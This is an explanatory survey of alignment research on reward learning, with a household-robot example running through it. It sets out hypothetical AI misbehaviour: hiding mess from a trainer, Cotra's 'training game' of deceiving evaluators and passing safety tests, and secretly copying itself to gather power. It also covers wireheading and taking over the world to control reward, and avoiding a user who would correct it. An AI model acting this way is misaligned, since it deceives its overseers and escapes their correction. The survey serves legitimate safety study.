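Turner's argument covers policies that reward adjusts directly. He thinks the main lessons carry over to planners but is less sure of the details, and suspects that much depends on how heavily a system relies on search while acting. Byrnes mainly considers planners with two learned parts: a model of the world, which predicts a plan's outcome, and a value function, which scores the predicted outcome. After each reward, training adjusts the value function to predict rewards better.

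Such a planner chooses plans by the value function, so it does not automatically pursue reward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse a highly addictive drug. They would find the drug very rewarding, but they judge the plan to take it by their present values and reject it, so they never experience the reward. What a planner comes to value depends heavily on what it notices just before the reward arrives. Byrnes argues in *Reward button alignment* that if the planner can see a person pressing a button, the press will get most of the credit for the reward, and the planner will come to value the button being pressed.

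This suggests hiding the button. Byrnes describes the proposal in *Self-dialogue* (2025), an argument between an optimistic and a pessimistic version of himself. After an AI sends an email, its operators pause the AI, take their time reading and scoring the email, and then restart the AI with the reward going straight into its learning system. From the AI's perspective, the reward arrives as it sends the email, with no button press or frown to observe.

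Two stories in the dialogue explain why this might work. In one, a machine gives you a cookie whenever there is a wispy cloud overhead. You come to want the cookies, and you would break into the machine to get them. In the other, somebody behind a one-way mirror stimulates your brain's reward system whenever you look at a wispy cloud. You come to like looking at clouds, and you still like them after the person steps out and explains the device. You had nothing else to attribute the reward to, so you attributed it to the clouds. A planner whose trainer hid the button might become attached to its work in the same way. The optimist makes a related point about an agent that always recharges batteries exactly when doing so earns the most reward. Perhaps it wants reward, or perhaps it just wants to recharge batteries under those conditions, and its behavior in familiar surroundings wouldn't show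 which.

Byrnes still rejects the plan because hiding the button does nothing about the trainer's mistakes. Over many emails, the AI will meet cases where a good email differs from one that readers will score well, and credit will move towards the second. By the end of the dialogue, the two sides agree that the AI will probably care about human feedback. It might do so explicitly, which the operators could perhaps avoid, or implicitly, for instance by disliking only cheating that leaves visible traces. They consider implicit caring the best realistic outcome, but still a very bad one. Byrnes worries that such an AI would secretly copy itself onto the internet to gather money and power, because a well-resourced accomplice is useful for almost any goal.

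An optimist can still argue that the AI might refuse to take the first step toward manipulation, as people refuse the drug. The pessimist replies that there may be no obvious first step, because flattery turns into manipulation gradually and a learner can only discover what the rules forbid by sometimes breaking them. Byrnes says nobody has built this kind of AI yet, so these arguments have no direct experimental support. The problem of mistaken button presses, however, doesn't depend on planning and applies equally to the rubbish robot.

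### Means that become ends

A trainer who is never fooled can still teach the wrong thing by rewarding a step on the way to the goal. Marklund and colleagues show how badly this can turn out in an abstract world with three states, which can be pictured as a kitchen robot waiting for the next dinner, heating the oven or serving a roast. To the people it cooks for, each moment of waiting is worth 0, each moment of heating the oven is worth −1, and serving is worth a large number, *M*. Each time a waiting robot tries to move on, it reaches the oven with only a small probability, ε. Once there, it can stay or go on to serve, and after serving it has to wait again.

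Let *M* be 100 and ε be 0.01. A robot that always moves on spends about 100 steps waiting for each step at the oven and each step serving, so it earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step. A robot that stays at the oven earns −1 a step, the worst result available. Suppose the learned reward gives the hot oven 5 points, a twentieth of the value of the roast. Under this reward, staying at the oven earns 5 a step and serving dinners earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step, so a learner that maximises it leaves the oven on for ever.

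Marklund and colleagues prove a general version. Let *r* be the true reward and *V*\* the value of being in a state, counting the rewards a perfect agent would go on to collect. They consider learned rewards equal to (1 − β)*r* + β*V*\*, apart from a change of scale or starting point, so β measures how far the learner has confused reward with value. For any fixed β above zero, the best policy under the learned reward is the worst under the true reward, provided *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

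The mixing can come from a standard way of learning rewards. When people compare two single steps from the same starting point, they tend to prefer the one that leads somewhere better. A method that assumes they are judging only immediate reward will therefore learn *V*\* instead of *r*. With the kitchen's numbers, it would assign 0 to waiting, about 97 to the hot oven and about 99 to the roast. If people compare longer stretches of behaviour, the method learns a mixture of the two.

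The error is so serious in the kitchen because the robot can't serve roasts often but can heat the oven without limit. Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. Other researchers trained an agent on a learned reward, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards recovery, but a therapist rewarded for that step might repeat it indefinitely, since a patient who recovers stops coming.

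Clearing the table is safer, because the table needs clearing again every night. Packing for the summer holiday happens only once a year, so it is more like the roast. A changing pattern of presses could help with packing. Once the robot knew how to pack the suitcases, the trainer could stop rewarding it for getting them out. But the robot would have to treat the missing presses as a correction, and the trainer would have to stop in time.

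## The view that the learner settles on the human's judgement

The household robot's chores changed every week, but the same person inspected the table, the post and the ferns, with the same tastes and the same habit of not looking under rugs. A learner that needs one explanation for all three weeks can infer that reward follows this person's verdict. However, predicting a verdict is different from judging the work oneself.

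Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, drew the underlying distinction in *Two Kinds of Generalization* (2015). Suppose people label some videos and a machine learns to label more. The machine might predict which label a person would give, or it might model the things in the videos, roughly as a person's brain does, and pick the label that fits. Both methods give the label "apple" to a video of an apple. But suppose the next video shows only a written offer to pay the labeller $100 for the answer "apple". A machine using the first method has to predict whether the labeller would take the money, while one using the second only has to detect that the video shows no apple.

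Christiano expected a search for short programs to produce the label predictor and a search for small circuits to produce the other machine. A short program can simulate a person because it can run for a very long time, while a circuit needs separate parts for each step of the simulation.

A robot that knows there is clutter under the rug could reason like the trainer and conclude that the room is untidy, or reason about the trainer and conclude that nobody will look there.

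### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this distinction into a detailed thought experiment. A computer guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate. A network called the predictor takes a camera's footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The owner judges the predicted footage, and the computer carries out a plan whose footage looks good. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can also produce footage that looks good.

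The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to judge with certainty, and hope it will also give answers that match what the predictor represents in the scenes they can't judge.

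Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether a person would call that "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters agree when people can tell what happened, but after a theft clever enough to fool a person, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

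Since people produced the training answers, simulating people is in a sense the correct way to reproduce those answers. If the people make even one mistake, the simulator copies it and the translator doesn't, so the simulator fits the data better. Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside and asked whether training could be made to produce the translator when every answer was right. They kept finding ways it could produce the simulator instead.

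Penalising complicated reporters can favour the translator when the predictor is simple, but it favours the simulator when the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, while the translator needs only a sort of dictionary, whose length depends on the predictor. If the predictor tracks solid objects, it is fairly easy to translate its state into "two people are in the room". If it tracks molecules, atoms or fields, the translation gets longer with each layer, while the model of human thinking stays the same size.

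A penalty on computing time is harder to defeat. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator can look up the answer, while the simulator has to work it out again from the footage. The penalty helps only if the training scenes require a lot of reasoning, but people must still understand those scenes well enough to label them. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone would find a suitable set of scenes.

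"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that wait for the predictor to finish working out the footage, since the predictor calculates the diamond's location before its image on camera. The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he tampers with the camera, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, even though it is still uncertain whether he will steal it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either fact will therefore answer "safe".

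Another idea was to compare the reporter's answers across scenes. If two scenes are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably simulating people. However, a reporter could still learn to be consistent in every way that people can check. Christiano and colleagues suspected that such a strategy always exists, but admitted their argument was far from conclusive.

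The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters for giving more varied answers, which was meant to favour reporters that respond to the predictor's state. But a reporter can give highly varied answers without being any more honest, by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the footage.

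These counterexamples are all worst cases. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that would work however the predictor represented the world, so a counterexample only had to be possible. The counterexamples therefore don't show that ordinary training usually produces simulators. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a method this general exists. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggested training many reporters by different methods and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering.

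Christiano gives a more ordinary reason to expect a simulator in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. A machine that already has to predict people for its work can reuse that ability to predict which answers they will accept, but it may have to build a new one to report its own knowledge. The household robot, for example, has to predict where the trainer will look for the scissors and which letters the trainer will consider junk. By the end of week three, it has built a fairly good model of the trainer just to do the chores.

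Training on answers that people have written strengthens this effect. A reader of Christiano's essay noted that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that predicting which wording a person will choose requires some understanding of how that person thinks. As a remedy, Christiano suggested teaching the machine to recognise when one answer is unambiguously worse than another, and correcting it only in those cases. He thought this still had many problems.

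### Why honesty can at best tie

Mistaken feedback, which the diamond example mostly leaves out, is central to Ajeya Cotra's argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company training one network, called Alex, to do any work a scientist could do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people, and then does reinforcement learning on varied tasks, including mathematical puzzles, StarCraft, programming and business advice. People judge much of the work themselves and choose automatic measures, such as a game score, for the rest. The company trains away any bad behaviour it finds but takes no special precautions against an AI takeover. Cotra uses these assumptions to simplify the argument and does not predict that they will all hold.

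Cotra starts by arguing that Alex's varied work teaches it about its evaluators. A network that does only one job can memorise tricks for it, but Alex needs knowledge that is useful across tasks, and knowledge of its evaluators is useful in almost all of them. Alex can learn from their feedback what they look for, what they understand and what biases they have. The company has no reason to hide any of this, since an assistant that understands people is more helpful. Cotra compares Alex to a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect marks, and to a junior lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects promotion. GPT-3, her example of a language model, could not consistently predict a description of its own architecture, though this is no longer true of recent language models.

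The next premise is that evaluators make predictable errors. Random errors would do much less harm. A neural network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is still slightly more common than any particular wrong one. Likewise, a trainer who sometimes pressed the button by accident would slow the robot's learning without teaching it anything in particular. But a network can learn an error that follows a pattern. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by keeping quiet. She also notes that people underestimate the long-term costs of quick fixes and neglect harms that affect many people slightly. For example, an AI running a supply chain could improve the chain's daily efficiency, which managers notice,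 by making it less able to cope with a rare crisis.

A strategy that tracks what the evaluators will think gets the same reward as an honest one when the evaluators are right, and more when they are wrong and Alex knows it. Honesty could match it overall only if training never included a situation in which Alex could tell that deceiving people would increase its reward.

Suppose the robot works for 1,000 evenings, and on 30 of them there is too much mess to put away before the trainer gets home. An honest robot gets 970 presses, while one that hides the mess on those 30 evenings gets 1,000. If the trainer checks more carefully, so that hiding the mess works on only three of those evenings, the second robot gets 973. Better supervision reduces its lead from 30 presses to three, but the honest robot still gets fewer presses.

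Cotra calls Alex's strategy "playing the training game". It would produce excellent behaviour in every safety test, because failing a test would reduce Alex's reward. In the *Appendices* to her essay, she argues that the usual remedies change how Alex plays the game. For example, the company could have better-informed people grade Alex's conversations with less-informed ones. Twelve-year-olds could check what it told nine-year-olds, fifteen-year-olds could check what it told twelve-year-olds, and so on, in the hope that it would learn always to be honest. But Alex would know that the sequence had to stop somewhere. It could behave as if the best available graders were always watching, and still exploit their errors.

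Using a wider variety of evaluators has a better chance, since their errors might cancel out and leave honesty as the only thing they all reward. Cotra agrees that Alex would often deceive people less if it was unsure who would grade it. But it could still look for clues about the grader, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone. She adds that a fixed habit of being helpful and honest might always earn the most reward in a narrow job, but works less well when every task is unfamiliar and some contain traps. Such tasks also give the learner more practice at working out what will earn reward each time, which matters a good deal for a robot whose chores keep changing.

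Alex pursues reward in this story, and the evaluators' judgement matters because it is the source of that reward. If Alex could change the grading software so that a click on "thumbs down" recorded a "thumbs up", it would have the same reason to do so. Cotra considers such tampering more speculative than ordinary manipulation, partly because people would punish it severely if they discovered it. Even so, her argument supports the evaluator hypothesis only while pleasing the evaluators is the best available way to get reward.

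### The case for honest habits

Many researchers expect training to produce honest systems anyway. Christiano reported that a large fraction of the optimists he had spoken to over seven years expected to find a way to make capable models report their beliefs honestly. These optimists often appeal to gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments, and hope that it reaches some strategies more readily than others. Cotra responds to three versions of this idea.

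One argument is that telling the truth is easier than lying, because a liar has to keep track of what is true and what other people are supposed to believe. Cotra accepts that this could be enough to make the learner honest if honesty earned almost as much reward as lying. She expects the difference in reward to be larger, and notes that people do lie when enough depends on it, as undercover agents do.

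Another version compares Alex to a child. Adults catch children who steal, because children are bad at it, and most of those children grow into adults who don't steal even when they could get away with it. Perhaps Alex would also try clumsy tricks early on, be punished for them, and keep its dislike of tricks when it became cleverer. Cotra replies that early training could equally leave it with a love of novelty or some other attitude that happened to coincide with good results. She also doubts the comparison, because Alex would have read a great deal about reinforcement learning before its first reward and might start maximising reward almost immediately.

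The last version is that gradient descent has repeatedly worked better than theory predicted. For example, very large networks often do better than medium-sized ones, although theory predicted that networks with far more adjustable numbers than training examples would memorise the examples and fail on new ones. This worries Cotra because she sees it as evidence that training is good at producing networks that score well, including in new situations.

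She says she would change her mind if researchers could repeatedly predict, in different settings, when a network will learn something other than what it was rewarded for. For example, they might correctly predict that a network that can recognise red, when rewarded for approaching red objects, will approach purple ones instead because purple is more natural for gradient descent to learn. She thinks anyone who expects a powerful model to pass up reward is claiming to know a specific way that gradient descent falls short.

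This test seems too strict. A defender of honesty can accept everything Cotra says about which strategy earns most and still doubt that training would find it. In the example of the 1,000 evenings, honest tidying earns 970 presses, so training reinforces it heavily. Hiding the mess earns 30 more presses only if the robot tries it, and the robot may never try it if honest habits already determine what it does. As Turner points out, reward strengthens only the computations that actually ran. Honest reporting might also be faster, since the network has already computed what is true. Together, these points make a reasonable case that a robot trained mainly on correct feedback would not take up elaborate deception.

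They give much less protection against small errors. A chatbot can learn to flatter people without planning to, because its answers vary in tone and people will reward the more flattering ones slightly more often. A robot that is honestly trying to tidy up will sometimes knock a fork under the rug and be rewarded for it. In both cases the learner comes across the error through ordinary variation in its behaviour, and training can then move it towards the evaluator's judgement in small steps. How quickly this happens depends on how often the evaluator makes the same kind of mistake.

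### From behaviour to wishes

A learner could predict every press of the reward button and still not know what the trainer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann compared the lengths of different explanations and found that a preference for simplicity can't separate a person's wishes from their mistakes.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, a person's behaviour π is *p*(*R*), where *p* is the planner and *R* the wishes. In the sensible pair, the trainer wants the house in order and sometimes makes mistakes. But some absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, produce exactly the same behaviour. In one, the trainer has the opposite wishes and is anti-rational, always acting against them. In another, the trainer is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever they do, so the rug press was no mistake. In a third, the trainer has no wishes, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.

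These pairs are also very short. Suppose the shortest complete description of the trainer's behaviour takes a million bits. Any planner and wishes that produce the behaviour also describe it, because a short extra instruction can run the planner on the wishes. So no pair can be much shorter than a million bits. A degenerate pair consists of the million-bit description plus a line or two, such as "and wants nothing". It is therefore almost as short as any pair could be. In symbols, where *K* is the length of the shortest description and *c* is a small constant:

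*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(π) + *c* ≤ *K*(sensible pair) + 2*c*

The sensible pair can be at most slightly simpler than the alternatives, and it may be much more complex. It has to specify which of the trainer's actions were mistakes, and the behaviour alone doesn't show this. Describing the mistakes could take nearly as much detail as describing how the trainer thinks. The choice matters in practice because a robot that accepted the anti-rational pair would try to fill the house with dirty plates.

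Daniel Kokotajlo objected in *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2019) that this argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics, where preferring simple explanations seems to have worked well. Physicists explain events by combining laws of nature with starting conditions. One could build degenerate combinations from the shortest description of events in the same way, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens and ignores the starting conditions. Kokotajlo concluded that the sensible account of a person might also be the shortest, and that Armstrong and Mindermann had not shown otherwise.

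The inequality above leaves that possibility open, because it limits how much the sensible pair can win by but doesn't prove that it loses. Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to lose because it contains more information than the behaviour does. Laws and starting conditions also contain more information than the events, since they imply what would have happened if things had begun differently. But a physicist can often test that implication by running another experiment with a different start, and we have no similar test for whether a press was a mistake. The trainer can say "I didn't know about the rug", but that statement is just more behaviour, and every degenerate pair can account for it. People would believe the trainer because they already assume that others usually mean what they say, but a machine has to get that assumption from somewhere.

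### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Engineers who supply the missing assumptions will get some of them wrong, so it matters whether a small error about how people behave leads to a small error about what they want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They found that they could construct small biases in behaviour that produced arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions, which they considered reasonable, under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They checked these results on control tasks, with both simulated and human data.

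The standard formula for human choices shows how the bad case can arise. If a person prefers one outcome to another with probability *P*, and β is 1, the learner infers that the outcomes differ in worth by ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). A trainer who prefers real tidying to the rug trick 9,999 times in 10,000 seems to value it 9.2 points more. At 9,990 times in 10,000, the difference is 6.9 points, so nine more slips of the finger reduce it by a quarter. A few slips hardly change the result when choices are less one-sided, but they matter more as *P* approaches 1.

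A learner could directly model the cause of some errors. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting feedback based on what the evaluator believed had happened. Lang had earlier shown how a learner goes wrong if it assumes that the evaluator sees everything.

Suppose the trainer gives marks instead of pressing a button. One evening the trainer watches the robot put everything away and gives it 10. On another evening the robot uses the rug, and the trainer, who sees only a bare table, gives it 8. A learner that assumes the trainer saw everything will conclude that the rug trick is worth 8. Now suppose the learner knows that a bare table leaves the trainer 90% sure that everything is in its place and 10% suspicious of the rug. The mark is an average over these possibilities:

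8 = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (worth of the rug trick)

The rug trick is therefore worth −10. The learner has worked out that the trainer hates it, even though the only rug trick in the record earned a good mark.

The calculation works only if the trainer has some suspicion. If the trainer never considers the rug, the worth of the rug trick has no effect on any mark, so the learner can't infer it from any number of marks. Lang and Forré analyse when this kind of ambiguity remains. The answer can also be sensitive to errors in the learner's model of the trainer's beliefs. If the trainer's suspicion was really 20%, the same marks imply that the trainer values the rug trick at 0 rather than hating it.

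Since nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs exactly, Lang and Forré show that the learner can instead use a broader model, provided it is flexible enough to cover the evaluator's real beliefs. They tentatively suggest taking this model from the internal representations of a large pretrained network, adapted to imitate the evaluator's beliefs. The model is in effect a human simulator, useful here because it estimates what the trainer thought had happened, which the learner can compare with what did happen. The learner still needs a direct translator to know what did happen and to express it in terms that connect with the trainer's wishes.

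## The view that the learner settles on the button

A learner that infers the trainer's wishes from marks or presses treats each one as a message about something else. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent can never separate such a message from the thing it refers to. If people send the agent a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, and leave it to work out what, it may conclude that they were satisfied by the reward being sent, and "no observation can refute that". An agent that reaches this conclusion has a reason to interfere with the delivery of its reward, as the household robot would by pressing its own button. Researchers sometimes call this wireheading.

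### The box and the camera

The argument applies even if the trainer never makes mistakes. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen rules out mistakes by supposing that the box in his camera example is magic. It always displays the correct number, between 0 and 1, for how good the world is compared with how good it could be, and nobody can fool it by hiding problems. The agent still gets this number only through the camera, a program that reads the picture, and a wire.

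According to Cohen, telling the agent to make the world better would require turning that sentence into a program that does what the sentence means, because an agent chooses its actions by running a program. He has seen no convincing way to do this. Language models now follow typed instructions, but their developers achieved this partly by rewarding them, and those rewards also reached the models through some physical channel.

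After the agent has run for a while, its record fits both the distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model, in which reward equals the number the camera records. Other models are even more proximal, such as one in which reward equals the number sent along the wire. For the household robot, the clear table and the trainer's approval are distal, the button's movement is more proximal, and the electrical pulse from the button is more proximal still.

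Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a sheet of paper reading 0.9 in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The reward is 0.9, and it would match the paper whatever the two numbers were, because it physically comes through the camera. Experiments of this kind can therefore give the agent evidence against the distal model but never against the proximal one. Cohen says that if the agent never puts anything between the box and the camera, both models are equally correct.

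The distal model's initial plausibility hardly matters once the tests begin. Suppose the model allows for independent misreadings, each with a probability of one in a thousand. Every test then makes it about a thousand times less credible relative to the proximal model, so three tests offset initial odds of a billion to one in its favor. Exceptions for sheets of paper, photographs and screens could reconcile the distal model with the results, but with enough exceptions it becomes a needlessly long description of what the camera sees.

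The household robot ran a test like this by accident when its elbow hit the button in the hall, while Cohen's agent would run one deliberately.

### What Cohen assumes about the learner

In the interview, Cohen breaks the argument into six assumptions. The first is that an agent can't get beyond a certain level of competence unless it forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. That could be false for a narrow job that an agent can do from habit. A robot that clears the same table every night might never need to work out what it is supposed to achieve, while one whose chores change every week has much more need to.

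He also assumes that the agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so understands the value of information. It should test two explanations if they are about equally plausible and it will be acting for a long time, but not if one is a billion times more likely than the other and it cares only about its next five rewards.

Suppose the household robot earns a press on three evenings out of four by doing its chores, and it considers testing the button hypothesis by spending one evening pressing the button itself. If the hypothesis is false, the robot loses three quarters of a press on average. If the hypothesis is true, it gains an average of a quarter of a press that evening and every evening afterwards, because it can have a press whenever it likes. Let *p* be the robot's credence in the button hypothesis, and leave aside what the trainer would do on finding out. The test is worthwhile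 if the robot cares about more than 3(1 − *p*)/*p* evenings. With a credence of one in a hundred, that is 297 evenings, so a robot that plans a year ahead would run the test and one that plans a month ahead would not. With a credence of one in a billion, it is about eight million years.

Cohen makes two more assumptions about the numbers in this calculation. The first is that the distal model doesn't start out vastly more plausible than the proximal one. As with the chess program, this can fail when the equipment that delivers the reward is hard for the agent to represent. The second is that the agent can experiment without sacrificing much reward, which Cohen considers very likely because a brilliant agent can usually find a way to do so. The robot could press the button in the afternoon, before it starts its chores, and lose almost nothing. Short-sighted agents are an exception, because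 even a brief experiment uses up a large part of the time they care about. They are still not entirely safe, because an agent that cares only about the next hour of reward might look for a way to stop the clock that ends the hour.

Engineers could also build an agent that doesn't value information in the usual way. Cohen describes a pessimistic learner that keeps several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the worst outcome any of them predicts. Some model will predict a bad outcome for almost any untried plan, so this learner would probably leave the paper alone. Cohen expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that run such tests, unless somebody deliberately designs them not to.

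Even AIXI, the idealised planner that considers every possible program, might not run the test. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), an agent that acts on a universal prior doesn't explore enough and can keep that prior's bias indefinitely. If the robot began fairly sure that touching the button would end all future rewards, it would never touch it and so never find out it was wrong.

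A strong initial bias helps only if it favours the right thing. Cohen imagines a chatbot whose users sometimes tell it "perfect, that's great". The chatbot never considers that reward could be anything except hearing words like these, but it may still be open-minded about what could make its microphone pick them up.

### What the learner would do about it

Under the four assumptions so far, the agent settles on the camera. To conclude that this would be a catastrophe, Cohen also assumes that the agent's possible actions include some way of taking over the world, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat less capable opponents at any game it is possible to win.

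An agent that wants the camera to see a 1 forever has a use for unlimited power, because something could always go wrong with the camera. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter mention asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. The agent could always spend more energy on reducing these risks, which would leave none for growing food. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that the agent might do something much simpler, such as overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen replied that the agent would expect people to notice and shut it down, so it would need to secure the computer as well.

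Other AIs might not make reliable guards. If they also maximise reward, the advanced agent can offer to arrange maximal reward for all of them, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse.

A sealed room might stop the agent from taking over. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, put the agent's computer in such a room with a human operator who gives the rewards. The agent cares only about the rewards it gets before the operator opens the door and leaves. It can't affect the outside world until then, so it can't increase those rewards by gaining power outside the room. Cohen et al. prove that, under a formal assumption, the agent's model of the world eventually reflects this.

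The room doesn't stop the agent from settling on the operator's keys. In the interview, Cohen accepts that the agent might manipulate the operator into rewarding it, but expects any harm to be limited to the operator's mind. If the agent only flatters the operator, people can adjust its training and try again.

### Marking some rewards as invalid

The host also proposed a remedy in which people put paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. The household trainer could do something similar by sweeping clutter under the rug, pressing the reward button, and then pressing a second button that tells the robot's learning system to ignore that reward.

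Cohen answers that the proximal model can adapt by becoming "reward is the number the camera sees, unless the cancel button goes down". The agent receives no reward in the cancelled cases, so no prediction the model makes about them can turn out wrong. The demonstrations therefore don't refute the proximal model, but they make it longer, while the distal model stays the same.

The extra length may help, because a simplicity prior makes a longer model less credible. But the trainer can't keep adding to this penalty by repeating the demonstration, because one exception covers every case that ends with the same cancel button. To make the exception longer, the trainer would need a method of cancelling rewards that is complicated to describe. Cohen thinks such a method might make the proximal model so complex that the agent never considers it, and he would like other researchers to find out whether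 that is reasonable.

The method also relies on the trainer catching every mistaken reward. If the robot hides some clutter and the trainer presses the reward button without noticing, nobody cancels the reward, and that reward still counts against the task hypothesis. A robot that adopts the amended proximal model also has a new reason to interfere, because stopping the trainer from reaching the cancel button would protect its reward.

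### AIXI and the delusion box

The idea that a reward-maximiser might try to control the source of its reward is older than the magic box. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in 2005 Hutter discussed the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI that people reward, might manipulate or threaten those people to get more reward.

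Cohen and colleagues (2021) point out that one of AIXI's hypotheses is "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". This hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate the others as AIXI gains experience. AIXI would then take over the world to control the key, if it could find a way.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already studied what AIXI-like agents would do with a device they called a delusion box. The agent can write a program for this box, and the program changes the agent's observations before they arrive. They compared four kinds of agent:

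| What the agent seeks | What it does with the delusion box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Sends itself the maximum reward at every step |
| A goal defined by what it observes | Sends itself observations that satisfy the goal |
| Correct predictions of its next observation | Sends itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge of its environment | Avoids relying on the box, because its own program can't teach it much |

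Giving the household robot a goal instead of a reward doesn't necessarily avoid the problem with the button. If the goal is "see a clear table", the robot can achieve it by looking at a photograph of one.

Ring and Orseau also calculated how confident the reward-seeker must be that the delusion box exists before it will use it. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to having a box, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get perfect reward in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*). This threshold is 80% if *r̄* is 0.75, and about 57% if *r̄* is 0.25. Raising *r̄* can delay the switch, but the agent still gains from using the box unless it already gets the maximum reward.

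Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already explored enough to believe in the box. Cohen's argument supports that assumption by explaining why an agent with an ambiguous record would look for such a box.

After the reward-seeker finds the box, it can replace its reward and leave its other observations unchanged, so it can still see the world and reason about it. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simple case where the only alternative to the agent's own program was one that always got zero reward, the reward-seeker behaved exactly like an agent whose sole purpose was to survive, because it could have all the reward it wanted as long as it kept its program.

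### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent might know exactly how its reward arrives and still have no reason to tamper with it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) look for ways to design such an agent. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, from tampering with the information that goes into it.

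One of their designs protects the reward function. They credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. An ordinary agent predicts the rewards it will receive, including any it will receive from an altered reward function. Schmidhuber's agent uses its present reward function to judge everything it predicts will happen. In symbols, where *S<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the world at time *t*, Θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the setting of the reward function at that time, and *k* is now:

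ordinary agent: maximise the sum of *R*(*S<sub>t</sub>*; Θ<sub>*t*</sub>)

present-function agent: maximise the sum of *R*(*S<sub>t</sub>*; Θ<sub>*k*</sub>)

If the agent changes the function tomorrow, the change can't improve the score it gives to the plan today.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The people in charge want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Two tiles switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1, and the agent can also visit a user who restores the intended settings. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything, while an agent that judges plans by its current reward function leaves the tiles alone.

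How the agent treats the user depends on how it thinks about its own future. If it realises that a corrected version of itself will stop collecting rocks, it will avoid the user so that nobody corrects it. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if it will always pursue its present aims. This second agent neither avoids the user nor seeks the user out to get its reward function changed, so people can still correct it. One drawback is that it may put itself in a position where it can't achieve the next aim they give it.

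The design does not protect the information that goes into the reward function. In another version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent can see in the goal area, and the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The agent's current reward function gives these pictures a high score, so the design does not discourage the agent from using them. Likewise, if the household robot's reward function gives one point whenever the button is down, the robot has a very good reason to press the button, even though it has no reason to rewrite the function.

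In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard suggested defining what an agent values in terms of its learned model of the world. An agent that taped a picture of a diamond to its lens would know there was no diamond behind it, so a reward function based on the agent's beliefs wouldn't count the picture as a diamond. Everitt and colleagues show that this can work if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. The reporter in the diamond vault also had to interpret beliefs correctly, and nobody had found a training method that was certain to make it do so.

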